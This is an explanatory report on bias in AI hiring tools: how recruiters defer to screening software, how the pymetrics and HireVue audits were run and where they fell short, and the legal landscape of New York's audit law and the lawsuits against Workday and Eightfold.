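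That explanation is plausible but unproven, because recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use the list, often based on how difficult the job seemed and its industry. The algorithm's top picks were slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters used the list (0.71) than for all vacancies (0.70), so those jobs may have been easier to fill evenly. The measure also includes everyone with an available CV, qualified or not. If many of the vacancies were in construction, the ratio would be below 1 even if the recruiters were fair.

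The improvement over the algorithm alone is more convincing. The Danish recruiters raised the ratio from about 0.7 to 0.79 just by choosing from the list. Wilson and colleagues' participants made no such correction, but they were amateurs with only four minutes and five résumés, while the Danish recruiters were professionals who were free to look elsewhere.

A better tool might make recruiters less careful. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when they had a higher-quality AI. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel".

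### Rejections that nobody opens

At Jobindex, recruiters could search the whole database, but many employers' managers read only the applications that the software passes. Those managers can reject unsuitable applicants but can't reconsider suitable ones that the software rejected.

Suppose 500 people from each of two groups apply, and 100 in each group can do the job. The tool passes 100 people from group A, 80 of them capable, and 50 from group B, 40 of them capable. A manager who reads all 150 files and judges every one correctly ends up with 80 people from A and 40 from B, so the tool's bias remains. The manager has no reason to suspect it either, because four in five of the people who passed are capable in each group.

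The tool rejected 400 applicants from group A, of whom 20 (5%) are capable, and 450 from group B, of whom 60 (13%) are. If the manager reads 100 randomly chosen rejections from each group, they should find about 5 capable people in A and 13 in B, a gap just large enough to pass the usual test for statistical significance. The manager can also use the sample to estimate how many capable people the tool rejected in total, which can't be done by reading only the files that passed.

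The sample has to be random, because a manager who reads only the rejections nearest the cut-off will miss anyone the tool scored very low for a bad reason, such as a long career break. Mixing in some passed files and hiding the scores also helps, since a reviewer who knows a file was rejected may look for a reason to agree.

This design rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. The nearest evidence is from Jobindex, where the candidates recruiters found outside the algorithm's list were the most balanced group. Sarah Bana suggests letting a random subset of applicants through the first stage, which would go further because the employer wouldn't have to rely on a manager's opinion of their files.

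### Changing how reviewers work

Having reviewers judge before they see the tool's score has the best support, from the studies that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed. It also records each reviewer's first opinion, so an employer can calculate how far the tool shifts its staff's judgments. On the GRE, ETS similarly used e-rater only to check a mark that a person had already given.

Having reviewers judge a file before they see the tool's output doesn't entirely remove its influence, since the pathologists had made their own estimates two weeks earlier and still moved towards the AI's. It also uses up most of the time the tool was meant to save, so an employer could ask for it on only a random share of files.

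The Danish results seem to show the opposite, since recruiters who saw the algorithm's list first ended up with more balanced contacts than those who never looked at it. But these recruiters used the list as a starting point for a further search and didn't have to accept or reject a verdict on each person. Seeing the tool's answer first may do less harm if the reviewer then has to go beyond it.

**Warning reviewers about bias** has mixed results. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 non-experts decided whether to grant parole in invented cases. They showed less sex and ethnic bias with balanced AI recommendations and a chart of the tool's supposed ethnic bias than when they decided alone. The gain over balanced recommendations without the chart was marginal. The chart's figures were random, so any benefit from the chart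 may have come from the reminder to think about bias, not from the information. Gaudeul and colleagues' warning didn't stop the biased tool from shifting professionals' choices.

Wilson and colleagues tried another kind of reminder, a test of unconscious associations between race and status. The University of Washington says bias dropped by 13% among people who took the test before choosing, but the paper's claim is more cautious. The test changed the overall pattern, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and participants who took it first were less likely to choose Asian candidates for low-paid jobs.

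Reviewers are often asked for reasons when they overrule a tool. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a paragraph, a busy reviewer will agree more often. Requiring a short reason either way removes that difference in effort, and a reason that cites something in the file is some evidence that the reviewer opened it. The support for this is indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with accountability, as well as with task and interface. Reviewers could paste the same sentence into every file, so somebody would have to read the reasons.

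Reviewers' reasons for overruling the tool deserve at least as much attention, because the European professionals' overrides partly reflected their own prejudices. Gaudeul and colleagues propose reviewing overrides for bias, and the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. An employer could compare, for each reviewer, how often people from each group gained or lost a place through an override. One reviewer may make too few overrides for a reliable comparison, but a whole department probably makes enough in a year.

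## How can a tool be audited before it decides anything?

An employer can test a tool while it still has no power over anybody's application. Regulators, vendors, auditors and researchers have each proposed parts of such a test. In a workable order, the parts are:

1. State what the score should measure.
2. Check that it does measure that.
3. Compute impact ratios for each position.
4. Run paired tests under several wordings.
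5. Look for an equally valid version of the tool with a smaller gap.
6. Run the tool silently beside the existing decisions.
7. Release it only if it meets conditions set in advance.
8. Keep checking random samples of its decisions.

None of the audits described below covered all eight steps. Most of the practical experience comes from pymetrics and HireVue, two vendors that paid outsiders to examine them.

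### What should the score measure, and does it?

*Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), by the consultancy ORCAA, covers HireVue's ready-made assessments for people starting their careers. The software scores recorded interview answers and games for eight competencies, including adaptability and dependability. ORCAA checked whether these scores predicted the ones that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, and reported that they did.

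That result shows only that the software copies the reviewers well, including any prejudice they share, not that people who score high on adaptability do the job better. HireVue hired a second firm, Landers Workforce Science, to assess validity, according to HR Brew's *What does an "audit" for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022).

A Pymetrics analyst starts by asking the client what the role involves and how it judges performance, and the client supplies performance data on the staff who play Pymetrics' games. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, describes this procedure, which the team audited at Northeastern University in summer 2020. They didn't examine whether the games measure ability or predict performance. Christo Wilson, who led the team, told HR Brew that he wasn't a cognitive scientist and didn't feel qualified to do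 so. A computer scientist is right to leave that question to others, but the employer then has to find someone qualified to answer it.

An auditor can test a language model that reads résumés using Castleman and colleagues' pairs, in which one candidate is known to be better. The researchers require the model's choice to depend on relevant qualifications (criterion validity) and not on irrelevant details such as a name (discriminant validity). An employer can build the pairs from its own job adverts without any past hiring records, and can build new ones later so that the test isn't in any model's training data. They treat a good result as necessary but not sufficient. A model may apply every requirement correctly even though the advert lists the wrong ones.

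### How many applicants does each position need?

Pooled figures hid gaps in the pymetrics records, so Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure adverse impact for each position. Pymetrics had already instructed staff to calculate the ratios separately for every combination of position and location. This is difficult because many positions attract too few people.

Suppose a tool passes 50% of one group and 40% of another, which is an impact ratio of exactly 0.8. An auditor wants an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant gap. With *p₁* and *p₂* for the two pass rates, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

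n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 is the usual cut-off for significance, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of success. Here n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, so the auditor needs about 385 people from each group.

Even that is too few for the two-part test in the pymetrics study, which also requires the measured ratio to be below 0.8. If the true ratio is exactly 0.8, the measured ratio will fall below 0.8 only about half the time.

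Few positions attract 385 applicants from a minority group. Bommasani and colleagues' figures imply that the average pymetrics position received about 90 applications from people who said they were Black, and the busiest positions raise that average. With 30 Black applicants and thousands of white ones, an auditor would detect the gap between 50% and 40% less than one time in five. The position is still the right unit to audit, but finding no gap in a small position is weak evidence that none exists.

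An auditor could combine similar jobs, but this can again hide adverse impact in individual positions. Among computer and mathematical jobs, the pooled impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, although one in six of the positions tested showed adverse impact against them. When the researchers grouped jobs by occupation, the gaps were visible only in architecture and engineering.

A vendor can also test a new model on data from people it has already assessed. Pymetrics tests each model on people who have played its assessment games and stated their race and gender. This gives it a large test group, but the group is not the people who will apply for the job.

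HireVue's rule at least allows for evidence that is too thin. As ORCAA describes it, the company looks for a ratio above 0.8 in a sample of at least 50 people per group and 400 overall. If the ratio is below 0.8 in a smaller sample, HireVue calls the result inconclusive and recommends that clients not use the assessment to disqualify anybody. This is the most sensible answer to the conflict, because it puts the burden of uncertainty on the employer instead of the applicants.

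The minimum sample is still small. Suppose a tool really passes 50% of one group and 35% of another, a ratio of 0.7. With 350 people from the first group and 50 from the second, the measured ratio would come out above 0.8 about one time in four.

### Paired tests, and the search for a fairer version

Vohra and Ravikiran concluded from their own paired testing that a result holds only for the interface and wording the auditor tried. They recommend that every audit use several formats, a planted bias, and equally strong applications for each group. Their results didn't change when the models returned decisions as function calls, the structured commands that programs send to one another. That is mildly reassuring for employers that build a model into recruiting software.

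Pymetrics' data are records of people playing games, which have no names to swap, so the Northeastern team tested its training process instead. They fed it deliberately skewed data to see whether it would release a biased model while reporting it as fair. It never did; it either produced no model or corrected for the skew. This is good evidence that the code does what pymetrics says, but the test didn't involve real applicants.

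Spoken interviews allow a paired test, because people with different accents can read the same answer aloud. When ORCAA published its report, HireVue had compared native and non-native speakers of English but had not looked at regional accents.

A tool that works may still favour one group. If another version might work equally well with a smaller gap between groups, the Uniform Guidelines tell employers to prefer it. Pymetrics uses software to search for such versions. The software tries many combinations of game features and shows a data scientist those that meet minimum standards of accuracy and pass the four-fifths rule. If two versions are equally valid, the data scientist picks the less biased one. If no version passes, pymetrics asks the client to redefine the role or choose other employees, and it abandons the model if that fails too.

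Because of the order of these criteria, a version with an impact ratio of 0.81 can be chosen over one with 0.98 for being slightly more accurate. In a small sample, that difference in accuracy can come down to one person. A model that classifies 37 of 50 employees correctly is 74% accurate, while one that classifies 36 correctly is 72% accurate. A vendor should treat versions as equally valid whenever the difference could easily be due to chance.

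Searching through many versions of a tool can also turn up one that passes by chance. If each of ten biased versions has a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 89%. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites a related worry, "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks whichever data or model gives the best-looking numbers. The remedy is to test the chosen version again on people whose data were not used to choose it.

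Outsiders can rarely tell whether a vendor could have used a less discriminatory model. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell in the case of pymetrics, because they hadn't seen how it developed the models it used. An auditor would need to see the versions the vendor discarded as well as the one it chose. Vendors also have little commercial reason to search hard for a less discriminatory model. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* points out that a thorough approach to fairness takes skilled staff away from building features and delivering models to clients.

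### A silent run, then release

In a silent run, the tool scores real applicants but nobody sees the scores, and recruiters decide as they did before. ETS did something similar when it used e-rater only to check human marks on the GRE. Neither ORCAA's report nor the audits of pymetrics describe a silent run, so the argument for one is based on what it would reveal.

The employer would learn how the tool treats the people who actually apply, which a test on past players can't show. It would also see some of the tool's mistakes. Suppose 2,000 people apply, recruiters interview 200 of them, and the tool would have rejected 50 of those 200. If 20 of the 50 turn out to be good hires, the employer has found 20 errors it would have missed if the tool had made the decisions. It still can't tell whether the tool is right about the other 1,800 unless it also interviews a few of them at random.

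A silent run also avoids a problem with New York City's rules for bias audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't specify whether an auditor should test the tool alone or the whole decision process that includes it. A silent run records the tool's outputs and the recruiters' decisions on the same people, so the auditor can compare them directly. Scoring costs little, so the main expense is paying recruiters to keep reading applications for a few more months.

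The employer should write down the conditions for release before it sees any results, since it could otherwise adjust them to fit the results. HireVue will not release an assessment if the gap between groups is both large and statistically significant. Pymetrics checks each model at two cut-offs, because a model can pass at one and fail at the other. It also requires two data scientists to complete a checklist before a model goes live.

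Those safeguards were weaker for some clients, because Pymetrics let clients change which demographic groups it tested or replace the four-fifths rule with another standard. The Northeastern team made no claim about these customized models, so a buyer that reads that the tool "passed" needs to know whether its own model went through the standard procedure.

### Checking the rejections afterwards

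Testing a tool before release can't account for every later change in who applies or how clients use the scores. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) describes a monitoring company, Arthur, whose dashboard alerts clients if, for example, a lending algorithm starts to reject more women. Pymetrics also tests its deployed models every year for adverse impact. The Northeastern team did not audit that yearly test, which should have caught the gaps that Bommasani and colleagues later found.

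Somebody has to read a random sample of rejections to check whether individual decisions were right, because pass rates don't show this. Suppose a careful reviewer reads 300 rejected applications and agrees with every rejection. If the tool were wrong about 1% of the people it rejects, the chance of drawing 300 with no mistakes would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true error rate is probably below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, if a random sample of *n* rejections contains no mistakes, the error rate is probably below 3/*n*.

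The result is easy to overstate:

- If the tool rejects 10,000 people, an error rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 100 wrong rejections.
- If only 30 of the 300 came from a particular group, the ceiling for that group is about 10%.
- If the reviewer finds one mistake, the overall ceiling rises to about 1.6%.
- If the reviewer notices only half of the mistakes, a clean sample supports a ceiling of 2%, not 1%.

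The published audits of HireVue and pymetrics include no such sample of rejections.

### Applicants whose group nobody knows

An auditor can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to them. Pymetrics told the Northeastern team that over 75% of players completed its optional survey on race and gender. But race is missing for most applicants in the records that Bommasani and colleagues studied, partly because some employers didn't allow the question.

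BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), an audit of pymetrics for New York City's law, left out 200,486 applicants of unknown race and gender, roughly three in ten. Among the rest, 50.7% of Black applicants and 55.4% of white applicants passed. If Black applicants make up the same share of the missing people, about 12%, and the white pass rate stays the same, the missing Black applicants would need a pass rate of about 30% or less to bring the pooled ratio of Black to white pass rates below 0.8. That is possible but unlikely, so pooling was a bigger weakness of this audit than missing data.

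Missing applicants could more easily change the results of other audits. Gerchick and colleagues collected the 116 bias audits they could find under the New York law up to November 2024, and calculated that the tools' impact ratios could often fall below four-fifths once the missing applicants were counted.

Auditors disagree about whether to infer people's demographic groups when that data is missing. Shea Brown, who runs BABL AI, says that most vendors come to an audit with little or no demographic data. In *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?* (2026), Brown describes two options, inferring groups from available signals or using synthetic or representative test data, and warns that both involve trade-offs and that privacy rules differ by place. Bommasani and colleagues refused to infer groups, and they had no names to infer them from.

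Guessing which group people belong to tends to make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose a tool passes 50% of group A and 35% of group B, a ratio of 0.7. An auditor labels people by surname, and 30% of those labelled B really belong to A, while 5% of those labelled A belong to B. The measured pass rates are 39.5% for B and 49.25% for A, so the ratio appears to be about 0.8. An auditor who knows the error rates can correct for this. BABL AI's criteria require vendors that infer race to carry the errors through to the final ratio. But the correction fails if people with typical surnames fare differently from others in their group.

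Guessing people's race is also objectionable in principle, since some of them chose not to state it when they had the chance. It is better to ask, and employers that forbid the question create much of the problem themselves.

Audits can leave out small groups even when their members answer demographic questions. BABL AI gave no impact ratio for groups that made up less than 2% of the total. That excluded 8,693 people of two or more races and 1,376 Native Americans or Alaska Natives, though both groups were far larger than the 385 needed to detect a substantial gap. A sensible minimum would depend on the number of people in a group, not its share of the total. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who built software to run these audits, list demographic inclusiveness among the problems that lawmakers elsewhere should address in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring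 systems*.

Bias against disabled candidates is even harder to test for because, as ORCAA noted, employers often don't collect information about disability and auditors can't easily infer it. BABL AI listed disability and age among nine characteristics that pymetrics had not tested. HireVue did ask an advocacy group for neuro-atypical candidates to review its interview questions. Such a review can catch confusing questions, but it can't measure how often disabled candidates pass.

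Even a complete set of scores would leave out people who quit partway through. Suppose 100 disabled and 100 non-disabled people start an assessment, 60 of the disabled applicants and 95 of the others finish, and 60% of the finishers in each group pass. The impact ratio is 1.0 among finishers but 0.63 among everyone who started, because 36 disabled and 57 non-disabled applicants passed. HireVue found suggestive evidence that some groups were more likely to abandon its assessment, so an audit should count starters as well as finishers.

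### Who should do the audit?

A vendor's own staff have the best access to the tool but the least independence, and outsiders have the reverse problem. Each of these four arrangements was a different compromise between access and independence.

| Who looked, and at what | What they could examine | The vendor's influence | What they published |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCAA, HireVue, 2020 | Interviews and documents about one use of the software | Hired the auditor and chose the use with it | An eight-page report |
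| The Northeastern team, pymetrics, 2020 | Source code, seven completed projects, and the data for one of them | Paid a grant in advance; had 30 days to fix problems before publication | The full report, minus one confidential section |
| BABL AI, pymetrics, 2023 | The vendor's test results, documents and samples of data | Hired the auditor and ran the tests itself | Pass rates and verdicts |
| Bommasani and colleagues, pymetrics, 2026 | Records of 4.2 million applications | Could remove confidential information but not veto findings | A full paper |

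The Northeastern team chose to accept money, arguing that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them and graduate students would work for nothing. The grant went to the university, and all of it arrived before pymetrics saw the findings. The team also kept its tests secret until the end. In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson has published the contract, the budget and a promise not to work for pymetrics' competitors. A later peer-reviewed version, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, has four pymetrics employees as co-authors, so the original report is more independent.

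Brown calls an audit more thorough when the auditor runs the tests directly than when the auditor verifies the company's own tests. In its 2023 audit of pymetrics, BABL AI verified the company's own tests. BABL AI states in its report that its fee didn't depend on the verdict, but a vendor can still choose which auditor to hire the following year.

Commercial pressure can affect an audit before it starts. Cathy O'Neil, who founded ORCAA, told The Markup that she most often lost work because lawyers feared an audit would find a problem that the company couldn't fix and could no longer deny knowing about. Rumman Chowdhury, another auditor, said she had turned down audits when companies demanded to review them before release. Ryan Carrier, whose organization ForHumanity trains auditors, told HR Brew that without independent standards, audit reports amount to "a consulting gig".

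Independent researchers avoid that pressure, but they depend on vendors to share data voluntarily. Bommasani and colleagues expect their findings to make vendors less willing to do so. They suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the EU already requires of very large online platforms. Publication needs rules too, because Gerchick and colleagues found that some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier results.

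### Tools that passed

Pymetrics passed both of its outside audits. In 2020, the Northeastern team confirmed that Pymetrics' process produced models that met the four-fifths rule. In 2023, BABL AI gave it an overall "PASS" based on applications from 2022, with an impact ratio of 0.915 for Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues found an almost identical pooled ratio for 2018 to 2022, but the pooling concealed adverse impact in particular positions.

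Neither auditor had claimed much more than it had tested. BABL AI wrote in its report that the audit did not certify the model as "bias-free". But the claims became stronger as they were passed on. A public summary of another BABL AI audit, issued in the name of pymetrics' owner, Harver, told candidates that the assessments "are fair" and that different groups had "nearly equal chances of advancing". Sarah Bana told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that buyers tend to accept such findings without question, and that she had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice.

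The auditors' answers mostly concern the scope of an audit. Christo Wilson told HR Brew in 2022 that pymetrics had passed, but only on bias. In April 2026, a month before the pymetrics findings became news, Brown wrote that a tool behaves differently in hourly warehouse hiring than in professional services and that an audit should reflect this. BABL AI's published summary for pymetrics gives one set of ratios for all jobs combined.

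HireVue's critics, by contrast, objected to how the company used its audit and did not report a measured bias. Its press release quoted ORCAA's finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA also wrote in its report that the audit was not comprehensive, that it had accepted HireVue's word on which fixes were complete, and that the case it examined was not necessarily typical. HireVue replied that it had published the whole report and that the press release specified which use the audit covered. O'Neil said she could not comment.

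That audit led to changes, though one of them is not clearly an improvement. HireVue sends about 5% of videos to a human reviewer because they contain too little to score. Minority candidates gave very short answers more often, so a larger share of their videos went to human reviewers. HireVue then had the software score short answers as well, and the groups' videos now go to human reviewers at similar rates. The report doesn't show whether the software judges answers like "I don't know" more fairly than a person would.

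MacCarthy, another of HR Brew's interviewees, said that a good standard might take a decade or two and that companies should meanwhile apply the four-fifths rule, which they can do quickly. That is a fair reason to use a crude measure, but not to pool results across positions, since a vendor with the data for a pooled ratio can calculate one for each position in minutes. Pooling can also hurt the companies that rely on it. JD Supra's *NYC Local Law 144* warns that an employer or vendor that has published an analysis that pools too much data may struggle to object when somebody uses the same method against it.

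## What checks does the law require, and who is liable?

No US federal law requires an employer to test a hiring tool before using it. Employers and vendors mostly face legal challenges afterwards, if a rejected person learns enough to sue. New York City requires an audit, several states require employers to disclose that they use such tools, and the EU will require vendors to test hiring and education tools from December 2027. US employers are legally responsible for the tools they use, and one lawsuit is testing whether vendors are too.

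### New York City's audit law

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for jobs or promotions. Employers must get an independent bias audit every year, post the results publicly and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They must give candidates this notice at least 10 business days before using the tool.

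The audit consists mostly of calculating impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The law relies instead on employers' embarrassment and on the risk that a rejected applicant will use the figure in a discrimination claim.

For tools that give scores, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of everyone assessed. An employer may use a much higher cut-off, at which the same small difference in average scores produces a much lower ratio between the groups' shares. If two equally large groups' averages are 2 points apart and the standard deviation is 10, the published ratio is 0.85. With a cut-off 20 points above the higher average, the ratio is 0.61.

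The auditor may also combine records from many employers that use the same tool, and the rules don't require a separate ratio for each job. An employer can rely on a combined audit if it gave the auditor its own records or has never used the tool before. A retailer that supplies 500 of 100,000 applications could have a ratio of 0.5 in its own hiring and barely change the published ratio.

Many employers can avoid the audit. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion, and the city's rules limit that to three cases: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. A company that gives the software's score and an interview equal weight is therefore not covered.

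### Who complied

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing is breaking the law, has no such tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the definition. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, and the researchers suggest that employers' freedom to decide whether they are covered may also explain this.

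The state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor complaint handling and inaccurate reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, where the department had found one. These may not all be violations, because the auditors, like the students, had trouble telling which companies the law covered. The department struggled most when employers disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's own summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

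Employers that broke the law were therefore least likely to be penalized if they disclosed nothing. The fines can add up, since each day of use counts separately. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days could owe up to $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 29, or $44,000. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that the department began proactive investigations and issued its first fines in 2026, but names no employer that paid one.

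### Suing over unequal results

Elsewhere in the US, the main legal check is the disparate-impact claim, which dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. Duke Power required workers to have finished high school or to pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the jobs well, and both disproportionately shut out Black workers. The Court ruled that the requirements violated Title VII, the federal ban on job discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

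Congress wrote the idea into the statute in 1991. As the Office of Legal Counsel describes the current test, a claim that reaches trial has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes unequal results.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap.

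Applicants rarely have the evidence for the first and third steps. A rejected applicant doesn't know who else was rejected, and any less discriminatory version of the tool is probably in the vendor's files.

An employer can't avoid liability by buying the software from a vendor. Under the Uniform Guidelines, a test's reputation, the seller's promotional literature and the number of other customers don't count as proof of validity. An employer that relied on a vendor's "bias-free" brochure would have to produce evidence of validity at the second step, and the vendor might have none.

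### Mobley v. Workday

Until recently, few people asked whether the vendor could also be liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023, claiming that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that employers rejected him every time, once in the middle of the night, within an hour of his application.

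No court has found that they do. The rulings so far concern which claims may proceed, who may join them, and what evidence Workday must hand over. Most came after Workday asked the judge to dismiss claims, a stage at which the judge assumes the complaint is true and asks whether the conduct it describes would break the law. Bussing (2026), in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, says the court did little in one much-discussed ruling.

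The ruling with the widest consequences came in July 2024. Title VII and the age and disability laws also cover an employer's agents, and Judge Rita Lin accepted that Workday could plausibly be an agent because its customers may have handed over their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, this depended heavily on how much the software automated and how much authority it had. The Next Web's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI hiring bias, judge rules* reports Workday's reply that it only supplies software and does no hiring. If the agency theory holds, a vendor whose software really only sorts files for a recruiter has a good defence, but a vendor whose software rejects candidates does not.

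In May 2025 the judge let the plaintiffs notify other applicants over 40, who could then join the age claim. Workday objected that this might mean contacting hundreds of millions of people. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California replied in its order that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". Labor and Employment Law Insights reported that Workday had told the court employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the relevant period. That number includes rejections by people, so it does not measure the reach of Workday's AI. Applicants had until March 7, 2026 to join, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers at Wiggins Childs in *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026).

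The applicants can be treated as a group only if they share a question that has the same answer for all of them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the judge identified that question as whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on people over 40, and thought common evidence could answer it regardless of how much weight each employer gave the system's recommendations. The pymetrics records suggest that answering it with common evidence may be difficult, because one vendor's tool produced adverse impact in some positions and none in most others. Workday can still argue later that the applicants' situations differ too much for them to be treated as a group.

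Several rulings followed in 2026:

- **March:** Workday argued that the federal age law allows disparate-impact claims by employees but not by job applicants, since Congress had repeatedly failed to amend it to cover them. Judge Lin disagreed, HR Dive reported. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have taken Workday's side of this question in other cases.
- **May:** Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. Workday's lawyers had curated the data, so attorney-client privilege protected it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.
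- **June:** Claims under California's civil-rights law survived, although some applicants lived and applied elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from California. The judge granted other parts of Workday's motion (Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*).
- **July:** Judge Lin refused to let Workday take the age question to the Ninth Circuit before trial. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists this, reported on July 6, as the latest ruling.

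The privilege ruling makes it less likely that lawsuits will make vendors' audits public. A company can have its lawyers test a tool, learn that it has a problem, and keep the results from the people it rejected. But the company generally can't cite privileged tests as proof of its good behaviour while refusing to disclose them. Plaintiffs can also have their own experts analyze application records, if they get enough of them.

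The disability claim doesn't depend on any mention of a diagnosis. The plaintiffs allege that the tools use gaps in employment, medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery as proxies for disability, since all of these correlate with conditions such as cancer and asthma. Local Law 144 doesn't require a ratio for disability, so a lawsuit may be the first time anyone checks a tool for this kind of bias.

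### An applicant's score as a credit report

A second lawsuit relies on consumer reporting law and doesn't depend on bias. In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik brought a class action in California against Eightfold AI, whose platform predicts how well applicants fit a job. They argue that the platform's "Match Score" is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, according to ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026). The case is now in federal court.

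The Act covers more than credit. A company is a consumer reporting agency if, for a fee, it regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. A report that bears on someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics is covered if the recipient will use it to make an employment decision. Background-check companies already work under these rules. An employer that buys a report must tell the applicant in writing and get their permission, and must give them a copy before rejecting them because of it.

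According to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), the complaint alleges that Eightfold compiled personal data without the necessary disclosures or consent, and labelled applicants with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any person reviewed them. In April, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that it makes software that employers build into their own systems to analyze information applicants themselves provide, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026).

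The dispute depends partly on where the data come from. A score that an employer's software bases only on the CV an applicant sent to that employer looks like the employer's own note on the file, but a score that a vendor bases partly on facts gathered elsewhere and passes to many employers looks much more like a background check. The plaintiffs allege something close to the vendor arrangement, while Eightfold describes the one limited to the applicant's CV.

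A win for the plaintiffs would let applicants bring a claim without statistics on thousands of other people, which disparate-impact law doesn't allow. But it would do little about unequal results, since a vendor could disclose every score, get everyone's consent and still reject one group more often than others.

### Washington's retreat

The federal government has stopped supporting disparate-impact claims. President Trump's Executive Order 14281, signed on April 23, 2025, aims "to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The Justice Department's June 2026 memo, which called the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional, provided the legal argument for this change.

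Under that memo, an employer could pass the second step of the test by showing that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. This is a very low bar for a hiring tool, because a vendor could say that its games find people who resemble current staff and that employers find this convenient, without testing whether those people do the job better. The third step would become harder for applicants, who would need specific evidence of an available alternative that works equally well.

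The memo's reasoning could also apply to the vendors that try hardest to avoid bias. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven, Connecticut, had discriminated against firefighters who passed a promotion exam when it threw out the results because white firefighters had done better. The Office of Legal Counsel argues more broadly that even a neutral-looking action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, a vendor that chooses one of two equally accurate models because it has a smaller racial gap may be breaking the law. A reasonable answer is that New Haven took results away from people who had already earned them, while the vendor chooses before anyone has applied. The memo's third step also assumes that an employer should sometimes switch to the less unequal practice, which it can hardly do without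 looking at the gap.

Employers can still lose a disparate-impact case because, as Crowell & Moring points out, the memo doesn't have the force of law. But the memo has changed who will bring these cases. Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can continue, and states can enforce their own statutes. Mills reports that on September 17, 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states issued joint guidance describing disparate-impact liability as valid and enforceable under state and federal law.

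Students have weaker legal protection than job applicants. Title VI, the federal law against discrimination by race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, covers most US universities. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue under it over unequal effects alone, and the Justice Department removed its rules against such effects in December 2025. A student who could prove that an AI-text detector flags non-native speakers more often would have no straightforward federal claim unless the university meant to discriminate.

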